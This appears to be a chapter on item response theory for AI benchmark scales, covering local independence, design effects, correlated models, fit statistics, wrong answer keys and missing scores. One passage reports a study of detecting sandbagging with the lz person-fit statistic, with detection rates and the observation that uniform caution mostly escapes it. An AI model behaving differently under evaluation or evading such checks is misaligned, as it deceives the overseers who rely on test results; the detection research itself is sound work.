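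Its difficulties show what the added flexibility costs. AI models and groups of people had scores in only 6% of the cells, and repeated runs of the fit at first settled on different sets of axes. Part of the trouble is that the data alone cannot fix the axes. An analyst can replace coding and mathematics ability with their average and half their difference, adjust the items' weights to match, and get identical predictions:

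k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ = (k₁ + k₂)(θ₁ + θ₂)/2 + (k₁ − k₂)(θ₁ − θ₂)/2.

The project required positive weights, which removes some of this freedom. It also had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis, and that each new release in a family of AI models is probably better than the last. All ten runs then agreed on the axes, but four placed the human groups differently, mainly on the agentic axis. As a result, some forecasts of when AI will overtake people moved by months or years. The project had no scores from current frontier models on the axis for older tests, so their positions there came from its assumptions.

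The formula also assumes that strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. This assumption is doubtful for a task that needs both, such as writing a program to solve a hard mathematical problem. The project tried a version in which an AI model needs every skill at once, but the calculation did not converge.

### How a change in the mix bends the trend

If AI models have several abilities, a one-dimensional index can speed up or slow down even if each skill improves at a constant rate. Suppose the best coding ability and the best mathematics ability of any AI model each rise by 0.6 logits a year, and an index weights them equally. In the first two years, every laboratory specialises, so the best coding model and the best mathematics model are each one logit behind in the other's skill. In the third year, one laboratory trains a model that matches the specialists in both skills,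 so the highest index score rises faster than it did the year before.

| Year | Best coding | Best mathematics | Highest index value | Rise in the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | – |
| 2 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0.6 |

The index rises almost twice as fast in the third year, while the best available performance in each skill improves at the same rate as before. A forecaster who extends the line from years 2 and 3 will greatly overestimate the index in year 4. If laboratories went back to specialising, the index would stall for a while without any skill getting worse.

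The choice of benchmarks can similarly change how fast the index rises. If coding ability improves by 1 logit a year and mathematics ability by 0.4, an index based on equal numbers of equally informative items from each rises by about 0.7 a year. If new benchmarks shift the mix to three-quarters coding, the index rises by about 0.85 a year. Progress then seems to have sped up by about a fifth, even though neither ability is improving faster.

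The balance between mathematics and coding can shift even if nobody adds or removes an item. An item that AI models solve 98% of the time provides 0.02 units of information, while one that they solve half the time provides 0.25. Once models solve the mathematics items 98% of the time and the coding items 50% of the time, coding has about 93% of the influence on new ability estimates, and the index rises by 0.96 a year.

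Analysts cannot easily rule this out, because researchers write new benchmarks in response to what AI models can already do. *General capability*, an online essay, makes this point about the faster growth that the ECI shows from 2024. Reasoning models also appeared that year, and developers began to train much more heavily for mathematics and coding. Refitting the index to random selections of benchmarks, as Ho and colleagues did, can miss such a shift, as well as drift that most benchmarks share. Separate scales for coding and mathematics would be more informative, because in the example with the table, the best values on each would form a straight line.

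## Are answers independent once ability is accounted for?

The fits described so far assume local independence, so results on different items should be unrelated once ability is known. For an AI model of ability θ that attempts M items, this means

P(Y₁, Y₂, …, Y_M | θ) = P(Y₁ | θ) × P(Y₂ | θ) × … × P(Y_M | θ).

Under local independence, an AI model with a 70% chance of solving each of two items should solve both 49% of the time. Results on the two items will still correlate across a response matrix, because strong models tend to solve both and weak models neither. This correlation doesn't violate the assumption, which only concerns models of equal ability. But if 60% of the models with this 70% chance on each item solve both, success on the first raises the chance of success on the second from 70% to 86%, and local independence fails.

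### What links items

The classic case of dependence is a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) lists DROP, QuAC, RACE and SQuAD as well-known examples. It also counts the translations of one MGSM problem as a group. Questions written from one template, with only the names and numbers changed, can be nearly duplicates. In coding tests, a model that has seen a lot of one repository's code may do better than its ability predicts on every bug from that repository.

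Answers depend on each other even more in multi-step tasks. In the simulated network attack that UK AISI and CAISI used, a model that gets stuck after step 11 of 32 fails all the remaining steps. If each step were an item, a single obstacle would count as 21 failures.

Starting a fresh conversation for each question does not guarantee that answers are independent once ability is accounted for. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that answers to two questions can depend on the same factor besides ability, even if the AI model remembers nothing between them.

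Mathematically, such a factor is a second ability. But the statistician Paul Rosenbaum argued in 1988 that dependence among answers to questions about one passage does not normally indicate a new fundamental ability to read that passage. *Investigating Alternative Approaches for Analyzing Item/Task Model Data* (Olsen, Olsen and Smith, 2010) reviews his work and later methods for grouped items. A forecaster would want to report mathematics and coding separately but remove the effect of a single passage.

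### Q3 and testlet models

In 1984 the psychometrician Wendy Yen proposed a check for local independence called Q3. For each AI model on each item, the analyst subtracts the predicted probability of success from the actual result to get a residual. If the predicted probability is 70%, a success leaves a residual of 0.3 and a failure leaves −0.7. Q3 is the correlation between two items' residuals across all the AI models. It should be close to zero if the items are locally independent, and analysts commonly flag pairs above 0.20 or below −0.20.

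This rule needs a lot of AI models. With only 30 models, the correlation between two unrelated items has a standard error of about 0.19, so chance alone would flag more than a quarter of the pairs. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) instead simulates data that satisfy local independence exactly, analyses them in the same way as the real data, and sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of the simulated pairs exceed. Even then, the flagged pair may not be the source of the problem because, as Chen, Li and colleagues point out, such tests check whether the fitted model holds for all items.

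A testlet is a group of items that belong together, such as the questions about one passage. A testlet model adds a term γ for each combination of AI model and group:

P = σ(a(θ + γ − b)).

If γ is 0.5, the AI model does as well on this group as a model with half a unit more ability normally would. The fit estimates how widely γ varies between AI models. If γ does not vary, the formula reduces to the ordinary two-parameter model. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version in which each item also has its own slope for the group effect.

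A simpler remedy is to merge linked items into one item with several possible scores. *An item response theory evaluation of the Light and Spectroscopy Concept Inventory* (2017), a study of a science test for students, merged pairs of questions where one built on the answer to the other. One such pair had a Q3 of 0.51.

### How much evidence 100 questions contain

Suppose a test has 100 questions in 20 groups of five, and the residuals within a group have a correlation of ρ = 0.3. An AI model with an overall success rate of 50% would show this correlation if it had a 77% chance on each question in half of the groups and a 23% chance in the other half. With m questions per group, the variance of the total score is larger than under independence by a factor of

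1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Survey statisticians call this the design effect. Here it is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the test provides as much evidence as about 45 independent questions (100/2.2).

| Correlation within groups (ρ) | Design effect | Equivalent independent questions | Standard error of a 50% score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 71 | 5.9 points |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 45 | 7.4 points |
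| 0.5 | 3.0 | 33 | 8.7 points |
| 1 | 5.0 | 20 | 11.2 points |

If these were Rasch items that the AI model solves about half the time, ignoring the groups would give a standard error of 0.20 logits, when the correct value is about 0.30. Adding questions to the same passages helps little. Ten per passage would make 200 questions, equivalent to 54 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 67. Adding twenty new passages with five questions each instead would bring the total to the equivalent of 91 independent questions.

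When tasks fall into large groups, even a weak correlation within groups can noticeably increase the standard error. Bulut's median standard error of 0.14 logits on SWE-bench Verified is calculated as if the 500 tasks were independent. If they fell into 12 equal groups by repository, with a correlation of 0.05 within each group, the design effect would be about 3 and the standard error about 0.24.

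*Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends clustered standard errors, which use the scores to measure how strongly results within each group of questions vary together. These standard errors become unreliable when there are few groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several kinds of interval on small simulated benchmarks with grouped questions, and only the intervals from a Bayesian model that included the groups performed well.

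### Inflated slopes and overweighted families

Links between items also distort the slopes in the two-parameter model. The estimated slopes depend on how strongly items correlate, so extra correlation within a group of linked items is counted as sensitivity to ability.

Suppose a test has 100 questions, all with a true slope of about 1, and 40 of them follow one template. Suppose also that each right or wrong answer reflects a continuous tendency to succeed, and that these tendencies correlate at 0.61 for two questions from the template and 0.25 for any other pair. A least-squares fit with one ability then gives slopes of about 1.9 for the 40 template questions and about 0.8 for the other 60.

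Each success counts in proportion to the item's slope, so the template gets about 61% of the weight in the ability estimates, although it supplies only 40% of the questions. The estimates therefore partly measure skill at that template. A large family of similar items can dominate a scale more than its size suggests, whereas splitting a benchmark in two increases its influence only because it is counted twice.

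### How much dependence researchers have found

Few measurements exist, and most come from question-and-answer benchmarks and open-weight models. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* reports average Q3 values between 0.002 and 0.011 on five benchmarks. The share of pairs above 0.20, after an adjustment, ranged from 0.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to 2.1% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The study concludes that local independence holds reasonably well.

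These low figures are weaker evidence of independence than they seem. In the example with 20 groups, only 200 of the 4,950 pairs of questions belong to the same group, so the average Q3 would be only about 0.012, even though the dependence removes more than half of the evidence. Detecting such dependence requires Q3 values for pairs within known groups, such as questions about the same passage.

Hardy and colleagues fitted six ability structures to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, including one with a general ability plus a separate ability for each benchmark. Under all six, answers to some items were still related after accounting for ability. Every structure also underestimated how strongly items from different benchmarks were related, so grouping items by benchmark would not make the answers independent.

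Items with the same correct answer can also be linked after accounting for ability. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed the results of 1,348 language models on 5,761 items from BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks. They placed items close together on a map if the same models did unusually well on them. The 250 items of a navigation task formed two clusters, the 145 whose answer was "No" and the 105 whose answer was "Yes". A model that leans towards "No" would do well on the first cluster and badly on the second, whatever its skill at navigation. Two models had total scores only 14 items apart, but when Luo and colleagues removed the estimated effect of such leanings, the two models moved hundreds of places in the ranking in opposite directions.

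Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found a similar effect among 24 models on 500 MMLU questions. The largest pattern beyond general skill followed the letter of the correct option, and it depended heavily on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model that answered "A" 81% of the time. Ali then reordered the options and counted a question as solved only if the model was right in all four arrangements. Little dependence between answers remained, but the test could have missed some, since in simulations it detected a second skill half as strong as the first only about a fifth of the time.

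None of these studies measures how strongly bugs from one repository, or stages of one agent task, depend on each other. Such tasks make up a large part of current capability scales, so the correct error bars for those scales are uncertain.

### Related AI models

The likelihood also multiplies probabilities across AI models, which treats them as unrelated test takers. But AI models may share most of their weights, since many are fine-tunes (versions with some further training), merges or compressed copies of the same base model. Hardy and colleagues call this pseudo-replication, because a base model and its fine-tune tend to fail on the same items, so the fine-tune's answers add little new evidence. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), 21 models with the same architecture came from only six independent training runs.

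Models can also be related without sharing weights. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *TokenPrint* (2026) found that distillation made a student measurably more like its teacher.

Suppose a matrix has 200 AI models in 20 families of ten, and the residuals of two models from the same family have a correlation of 0.5. The same formula gives a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 200 models are equivalent to only about 36 independent ones. For an item that each model has an even chance of solving, the standard error of the difficulty rises from 0.14 to 0.33 logits. A very large family also shifts the difficulty estimates towards the values that fit its own members.

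Ali measured this kind of dependence directly. After a two-parameter fit, the two most strongly correlated of the 276 pairs of models were Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B. Each pair consists of successive releases of nearly the same model. The remaining sign of dependence disappeared when Ali kept only one model from each group of close relatives, but not when he removed the same number of other models at random.

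Models from different developers also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on MMLU. When two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. But a response matrix records only whether each answer is right, so agreement on the wrong option does not by itself violate the assumption of independence.

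*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the design effect to nine models from seven developers. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39 on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges (9/(1 + 8 × 0.39)). *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, although surprising outcomes can raise these correlations by making every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

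Neither result applies directly to an IRT fit. If all the models fail an item, the fit assigns it a high difficulty, which accounts for much of the correlation. That difficulty may be specific to current models. If they all fail because their training data have the same gap, a new model trained on different data may answer the item easily, and testing more of the current models would not reveal this.

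An analyst can keep one model per family or treat each family as a cluster, but either choice may leave few independent cases. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a minimum of about 50 clusters for reliable clustered standard errors. It warns that with 11 to 20 models, tests with an intended false-positive rate of 5% have an actual rate of 8% to 12%.

### What repeated runs add

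Running the same AI model on the same item many times reduces the role of luck. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 80 attempts at each of 120 competition mathematics problems. With the best ranking methods, a ranking from one attempt per problem ordered roughly 93% of model pairs the same way as the average over all 80 attempts.

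Repeated runs of an AI model on one item provide no evidence about other items or other AI models. The AI model may be unusually good or bad at that item for its ability, and this affects every run, so the runs' residuals can be correlated. If the correlation is 0.2, 80 runs provide only as much information about ability as 80/(1 + 79 × 0.2), or 4.8, answers to separate items of the same difficulty. At that correlation, no number of runs on one item would provide more information than five such answers. A fit that treated the 80 runs as independent would report a standard error about four times too small.

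Repeated runs of one AI model also cannot show that two questions need the same knowledge. The model either has or lacks that knowledge in every run, so its chance of success on each question stays the same from run to run, and separately drawn answers are independent. Ali found no detectable links between questions in 12 sets of such runs, although his test could miss small groups of linked questions. Links appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples. Llama-3-8B, for instance, tended to copy the answer letters from the examples. Detecting links caused by question content requires results from different AI models, preferably unrelated ones.

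## What do item-fit and person-fit checks reveal?

A fitted Rasch or two-parameter model predicts a probability of success for every cell of the response matrix. Item-fit checks compare these predictions with the actual results one column at a time, to find faulty items. Person-fit checks, which keep their name from human testing, do the same one row at a time, to find AI models whose ability estimates may be misleading.

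### Residuals, infit and outfit

A failure is much more surprising when the predicted chance of success was 99% than when it was 50%. The standardised residual takes this into account by dividing the gap between result and prediction by its standard deviation:

z = (Y − P) / √(P(1 − P)).

If the predictions are right, z² averages 1. A success gives z² = (1 − P)/P and a failure gives P/(1 − P), so failing an item with a predicted 99% chance of success gives 99. The two usual summaries are

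outfit = Σz² / n,

infit = Σ(Y − P)² / ΣP(1 − P),

where n is the number of results. For an AI model the sums run over its items, and for an item they run over the AI models. Outfit reacts strongly to a few surprises on items far from the AI model's ability. Infit gives more weight to items of about the right difficulty.

According to *Rasch fit statistics and sample size considerations for polytomous data*, a fit statistic of 1.25 means 25% more variation than the model predicts, and 0.70 means 30% less. *Psychometric Metrics*, the documentation for the AI evaluation toolkit torch_measure, treats an infit above 1.3 as a sign of noise and one below 0.7 as a sign of suspicious regularity.

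In the earlier example, three items had difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and an AI model that solved any two of them got an ability of 0.80. Its fit depends on which item it failed. The table also includes lz, a person-fit statistic explained below.

| Item failed | Outfit | Infit | lz | Share of AI models with two successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 67% |
| Middle | 1.20 | 1.37 | −0.55 | 24% |
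| Easiest | 2.57 | 1.95 | −1.91 | 9% |

Three items are far too few to show that an AI model misfits. Even among ordinary AI models with two successes, one in eleven would have an outfit as high as 2.57.

### The person-fit statistic lz

Drasgow, Levine and Williams introduced lz in 1985. It compares the log-likelihood of an AI model's results with the value expected at its ability, and divides the difference by the standard deviation:

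lz = Σ(Y − P) logit(P) / √(ΣP(1 − P) logit(P)²).

Negative lz values mean that the results are less probable than expected. If the true ability were known, lz on a long test would follow a standard normal distribution, and about 5% of well-fitting AI models would fall below −1.645.

In practice, analysts compute lz from an estimated ability, the value that best fits the results, so lz varies less than it should. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, gives a simpler derivation of a correction Tom Snijders published in 2001. The corrected statistic divides by a smaller standard deviation. On a test with 100 items at each of the three difficulties, the uncorrected lz of an AI model with an ability of 0.80 has a standard deviation of only about 0.80, so the cut-off meant to flag 5% flags about 2%.

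Suppose an AI model solves 76 of the 100 easy items, 69 of the middle ones and 55 of the hard ones. Its 200 successes again give an ability of 0.80, for which the predicted numbers are 86, 69 and 45. Its outfit is 1.21 and its infit 1.14, both below the 1.3 cut-off. But its lz is −2.7, or −3.4 after the correction. A well-fitting AI model would get a corrected value that low less than once in 2,000 tests. Outfit and infit measure the average size of the misfit, while lz also takes into account how many items support it. Like the standard errors discussed earlier, lz assumes local independence, so linked items can make it look more conclusive than it is.

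### What makes an AI model misfit

A Rasch ability estimate makes the expected total number of successes equal the observed total, so ten fewer successes than expected on the easy items must be balanced by ten more than expected elsewhere. The lz statistic cannot show which of these is the anomaly. The AI model with 76, 69 and 55 successes may have an ability of about 1.0 and have failed a dozen easy items because of a fault, or it may have an ability of about 0.5 and have memorised the answers to some hard items. Using only the two harder groups gives an estimate of about 1.0, while using only the two easier groups gives about 0.5, a difference of almost four standard errors.

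Different causes can also produce the same results. Suppose an AI model with an ability of 3 takes the same 300 items, and its tools crash on a random fifth of them. It solves about 225, its estimated ability falls to 1.3, and its outfit rises to 1.4. Refusing a random fifth of the items, or failing them on purpose, would produce the same numbers. If the model failed mostly the harder items, as a model with an ability of 1.3 would, the fit would look perfect but the ability estimate would still be far too low.

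Grouping the residuals by type of task can help explain why a model misfits. Unexpected failures only on tasks that need a web browser suggest a broken browser, and failures on easy chemistry questions about toxic substances suggest refusals. Narrow training shows up as unexpected successes throughout one subject, as with Claude models and coding. Memorisation is more likely if the unexpected successes are on published items and disappear when someone rewrites those items. Reading the transcripts often identifies the cause faster than any statistic, since a crash or a refusal is usually visible there.

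Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether lz can detect sandbagging, where a model behaves differently when it is being evaluated. They used 196 items from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests on which refusing counts as success. They used a system prompt to tell each AI model that it was under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. Depending on the run, this instruction applied to every item, only to items in the model's weakest category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. They set the cut-off so that lz would flag 10% of the 171 ordinary models.

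lz flagged 90% of the runs in which the model changed its behaviour only in its weakest category, and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It flagged only 35% of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout, because a uniformly cautious model looks like a model that is simply safer. Comparing the new ability estimate with an older one caught 84% of these, as the typical shift was 1.7 logits. Together, the two checks caught 94–97% of runs of every kind.

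These rates may not carry over to capability tests, because the models in the experiment made themselves look safer rather than less capable. They were also following a prompt, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that a model trained to evade such checks might be harder to catch. When sandbagging is rare, a 10% false-alarm rate also means that honest models can outnumber sandbagging ones among those flagged. If 5 of 100 AI models sandbag selectively, the check will flag about 5 sandbagging models and 9 or 10 honest ones.

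### Wrong answer keys and negative discrimination

An item has negative discrimination if success becomes less likely as ability rises. With a slope of −1, an AI model one unit above the item's difficulty has a 27% chance of success, while a model one unit below has a 73% chance.

When weak AI models outscore strong ones on a question, the usual cause is a wrong answer key. If the key for a four-option question is wrong, weak models that guess will match it about a quarter of the time, while strong ones choose the right answer and almost never match it. An ambiguous question can have the same effect if strong models see a reading that its writer missed, and so can a grader that rejects correct answers. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes a school mathematics problem with prices in dollars and cents for which the grader accepted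 "$7" but not "$7.00", so models that copied the question's notation failed.

The two-parameter model weights each success by the item's slope, so a success on an item with a negative slope lowers the ability estimate. This in effect reverses a wrong answer key. The Rasch model makes no such correction because it counts every success in the AI model's favour. Software that keeps slopes at zero or above, such as that of Qu and colleagues, can remove such an item's influence.

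An item with a negative slope may be sound but measure something different from the rest of the scale. On the safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied, models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful. A scale that mixed the two kinds of item would give one kind negative slopes, even if all the answer keys were correct.

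Truong and colleagues looked for faulty items without fitting an IRT model. Under the Rasch model, any two items should correlate positively or not at all across AI models, so an item that correlates negatively with most of the others is suspect. They used results from 40 to 91 AI models to rank the items of nine benchmarks this way, then had reviewers check the 50 most suspicious items on each. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of these items were faulty.

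### An audit of seven benchmarks

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) ran a larger audit with 114 models and 20,986 items. Four of the seven benchmarks require picking the best of several responses, and the other three are multiple-choice mathematics and science tests. They first removed 1,822 items, mostly because all the ordinary language models gave the same answer. They then estimated abilities from the items whose results roughly agreed with the overall ranking, so that faulty items would not distort the scale.

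An item-fit check fitted two curves to each item, with the abilities held fixed. One curve rises towards 100% at high ability, and the other falls towards 0%. Items were flagged if the falling curve fitted better, as it did for 874 items, or 4.6% of those fitted.

Checking 20,000 items by hand was impractical, so GPT-5.4 judged each answer key after reading other models' arguments for and against it. Excluding questions with no clear best answer, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had a wrong key. When items were ranked only by how many models disagreed with the key, the figure was 73.5%. Of all 874 flagged items, 81% had a wrong key or no clear best answer, compared with 3% (about 550) of the unflagged items. The check therefore found only a little over half of the faulty items.

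The judge and the check are not fully independent, since both rely on strong models disagreeing with the answer key. Leaving GPT-5.4 out of the 114 models barely changed the ranking of items, but a mistake that most strong models share would cause errors in both.

Faults were much rarer on multiple-choice tests, the kind that capability scales use. The three multiple-choice tests had 32 flagged items, about 0.5% of their total, compared with 6.6% on the other four benchmarks. Many of the errors in those four came from mechanical labelling rules, such as counting a response as better because it met a formatting requirement. Others were copied unchanged from older datasets.

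Six of the 32 were graduate-level science questions from GPQA. Experts had validated these questions, so Land and Bikel treated the six as false alarms. On such questions, weak models guess almost at random, while stronger ones agree on a plausible wrong answer. An item with a wrong answer key produces the same pattern, and only someone who knows the subject can tell the difference.

The same audit may also help detect AI models that have learned a benchmark's answers, because such models will reproduce its mistakes. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model (a model that scores other models' responses), agreed with the answer key on 78% of the suspect items, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have included the benchmark, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such tests, but the results don't show which.

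### Leaked items can look normal

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, another chapter of the textbook on AI measurement, says that leaked items tend to have a high outfit because weak models that memorised them succeed unexpectedly. But the effect depends on which models memorised the answer. Suppose equal numbers of AI models have abilities of −2, 0 and 2, estimated from other items, and one item has a true difficulty of 2. If a random tenth of each group has memorised the item's answer, its estimated difficulty drops to 1.4, its outfit rises to about 1.9, and its infit rises to 1.3.

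Now suppose that all the models with an ability of 2, and no others, have memorised the item. The estimated difficulty drops to 0.8, but the infit is only about 0.5 and the outfit 0.4. The item separates strong from weak models better than predicted, so most analysts would consider it very good, and a two-parameter fit would give it a steep slope and extra weight. This case is more worrying for a capability trend because the newest models are usually both the most capable and the most likely to have seen a published benchmark.

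Fit checks only find departures from the overall pattern in the response matrix. If every AI model has trouble with the same badly worded prompt, the trouble raises the item's estimated difficulty. An item that all models fail has no fit statistic. Land and Bikel had to inspect by hand 27 items on which every ordinary language model disagreed with the answer key.

### Large and small matrices

A chi-square test measures whether an item's misfit could be due to chance. The analyst sorts the AI models into groups by ability and compares the actual successes O in each group with the predicted number E:

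χ² = Σ(O − E)² / V,

where V is the sum of P(1 − P) over the models in the group. Take an item of difficulty 0 and 90 AI models, 30 each with abilities of −1, 0 and 1. The predicted successes are about 8, 15 and 22. If the actual numbers are 14, 15 and 16, χ² is 11.9, which chance would produce about once in 400 items.

With only 30 AI models and the same success rates, χ² is 4.0, and a value at least that large would occur by chance about one time in seven. Data from 30 frontier models are therefore not enough to detect the problem, even though the success rates of the weakest and strongest groups are each off by 20 percentage points. Gross errors in the answer key are easier to find. When Land and Bikel cut their panel to 29 models, 90% of the 100 most suspicious items still had wrong keys, compared with 98% for the full panel and 71% for a panel of seven.

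Short tests limit person fit in the same way. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compared people's answers on seven-question scales of computer skills with answers generated by language models. On the PC skills scale, infit was below 0.70 for 43% of the generated records, but also for 38% of the human ones.

In very large matrices, by contrast, the test flags even tiny misfits. With 9,000 AI models, errors of just two percentage points in the same two groups would also give a χ² of 11.9. No simple formula fits real data exactly, so with enough data the test rejects every item. *Using Rasch measurement theory to assess the psychometric properties*, a study of a depression questionnaire, therefore tested fit on ten random samples of 540 people instead of the full dataset. Another approach is to report the size of the misfit. *The Schizotypal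 Ambivalence Scale* uses the root mean square gap between the true and fitted curves, and counts a gap below 0.02 as negligible and one of 0.08 or more as large. By this measure, the misfit is about 0.16 in the example with 90 models and 0.016 in the one with 9,000.

### What to do about misfit

The best remedy for an item with a wrong key is to correct the key and rescore the answers. Dropping the item is simpler. Either change can move the top of the scale a lot. Suppose a test has 200 equally difficult questions, four of them with wrong keys. Model A solves 194 of the 196 sound questions, model B solves 180, and both are marked wrong on the other four. A leads B by 1.3 logits with all 200 questions, and by 2.2 without the faulty four. A few wrong keys can therefore make progress at the frontier look slower than it is. If the analyst removes them halfway through a series without rescoring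 the older models, progress can seem to accelerate suddenly.

Dropping items just because they misfit is risky. The GPQA questions that attract strong models to a wrong answer are valid hard items, and deleting them would make those models look more able. It would also make the remaining data fit better, whether or not the scale had improved. Fit statistics are therefore more useful for deciding which items to review than which to delete.

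An analyst can split an item that has leaked to newer models into two items, one for the older models and one for the newer. Each new item has its own difficulty and still helps to compare models within its group, but it no longer links the groups. In the earlier example with three anchors, splitting the leaked one would correct the shift between the two scales from 1.0 to 0.6. The analyst has to know which item leaked and have enough sound anchors left to link the groups.

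When misfit is concentrated in one subject, such as coding, adding a second ability to the model may describe the responses better. This changes the meaning of the general ability, so its old and new values are not comparable, and a forecaster needs a trend for each ability. Publishing a separate scale for the subject, as CAISI does for cybersecurity, leaves the general scale unchanged if the subject's items stay in the general fit. Removing them shifts the general scale towards the remaining subjects.

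A fit can also give misfitting results less weight. The current ECI does this for whole benchmarks, using their estimated noise levels. If unusual scores double a benchmark's estimated noise level, the fit treats the benchmark as if it had a quarter as many independent answers, even if those scores reveal a new skill.

The analyst can estimate the item parameters without a misfitting AI model, then hold them fixed to estimate that model's ability. This keeps its odd results from changing the item difficulties, and therefore the other models' ability estimates, which matters when there are only 30 models. The misfitting model's own ability estimate remains doubtful. If its tools crashed, the remedy is to rerun the test. If the cause is unknown, its scores by subject are more informative than a single ability estimate with a narrow error bar.

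## Do missing scores bias the scale?

Item-fit and person-fit checks use only the scores that exist. About four in five cells were empty in the table that Ho and colleagues fitted, and the fit used only the filled cells. Whether this distorts the scale depends on why the rest are empty.

### Three kinds of missing score

Let Y_obs stand for the recorded results, Y_mis for the results that the empty cells would have held, and M for the pattern of empty cells. *A Two-Dimensional Multiple-Choice Model Accounting for Omissions* sets out three cases, following the statisticians Little and Rubin:

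- Scores are missing completely at random if P(M | Y) = P(M), so that the gaps have nothing to do with any result. A server crash that wipes out a random batch of answers is an example.
- Scores are missing at random if P(M | Y) = P(M | Y_obs). The gaps may depend on recorded results, but not on the hidden ones as well. This happens if a laboratory runs a hard test only on AI models that passed an easier one, and the easier test is also in the matrix.
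- Scores are missing not at random if the gaps depend on the hidden results themselves, as when a developer withholds a bad score.

In the first two cases, the probability of everything the analyst sees splits into two factors:

P(Y_obs, M | θ, b) = P(Y_obs | θ, b) × P(M | Y_obs).

If the process that creates the gaps shares no parameters with the item response model, the last factor contains no abilities or difficulties, so the analyst can ignore it and maximise the likelihood of the filled cells. In the third case the factors do not separate, and the same procedure gives biased estimates.

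Which scores are missing often depends on ability, because testers know roughly how strong a model is from information outside the score matrix. This does not bias a fit that treats each ability as a separate unknown, provided models not tested on a benchmark would have done as well on it as tested models of the same ability. It can bias marginal estimation, which assumes all the models come from one population.

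Missing scores make ability estimates less precise even when they don't bias them. *Leveraging AI Graders for Missing Score Imputation to Achieve Accurate Ability Estimation* (2025) notes that item response theory can leave out missing scores, but that the estimates become less accurate as the share of missing scores grows.

### Hard tests and old tests

Testers tend to run hard new benchmarks only on strong models. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says that Epoch AI prioritizes frontier models, so its coverage of smaller ones is spottier. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and only models with an ability of 2 attempt it, so they score 50%. An analyst who fitted this benchmark alone and set the average ability to zero would estimate its difficulty as 0. In a joint fit, the models' scores on other benchmarks show that their ability is 2, so the estimated difficulty is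 correctly 2.

Missing scores bias the scale when testers choose models that they expect to do well on this benchmark in particular. If the chosen models are half a logit better at it than their general ability implies, they score 62%, and the benchmark's estimated difficulty falls to about 1.5. The models' estimated abilities also rise slightly. Ho and colleagues suspect that a shortage of good scores makes the newest benchmarks look too hard, and this selection effect may partly offset that error.

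Old tests go unreported when new models would score close to 100%. These scores are easy to predict from a model's ability and carry little information, so omitting them hardly biases the scale, although it weakens the links between generations of models. If a developer drops an old test because its new model did unexpectedly badly, the new model's ability is overestimated. Dropping a test because its answers have leaked lowers the estimate, since the leak had inflated the scores.

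The gaps in LiveCodeBench are less harmful. Its matrix is 88.8% full, because older models never attempted the problems that were added later. Stanford AIMS Lab describes these scores as missing by design and not at random, since the newer models with complete records also tend to be more capable. Comparing plain averages would therefore be misleading. A model that solves 60% of the first 713 problems and 40% of the other 342 averages 54% overall, so it looks weaker than an equally able model that attempted only the first set and scored 60%. A joint fit corrects for this. Because the gaps depend on dates, they cause bias only if the older models would have done better or worse on the later problems than their ability predicts.

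### Runs that stop early

Long runs fail more often, through timeouts and truncated answers. An analyst can score these runs as wrong or treat them as missing. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) treat them as missing in *GIM*, Meta's benchmark of 820 reasoning problems. They fitted a two-parameter model to 53 combinations of AI model and thinking level. When GPT-5.4 moved from high to extra-high thinking, its average score fell from 62.0% to 61.6% because 2.3% of its attempts failed outright. Its estimated ability, which leaves out those attempts, rose from 1.21 to 1.23.

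That rise is well within the error of about 0.05 on each estimate. It also depends on the assumption that the interrupted attempts would have gone as well as others on the same problems. Attempts that ran out of time were probably going wrong more often than most, in which case treating them as missing makes the ability estimate too high. If some of these attempts would have succeeded, counting them all as failures makes the ability estimate too low and makes long tasks look too difficult. Only 2.3% of attempts were interrupted, so the average score must lie between 61.6%, if all of them would have scored zero, and 63.9%, if all would have scored full marks.

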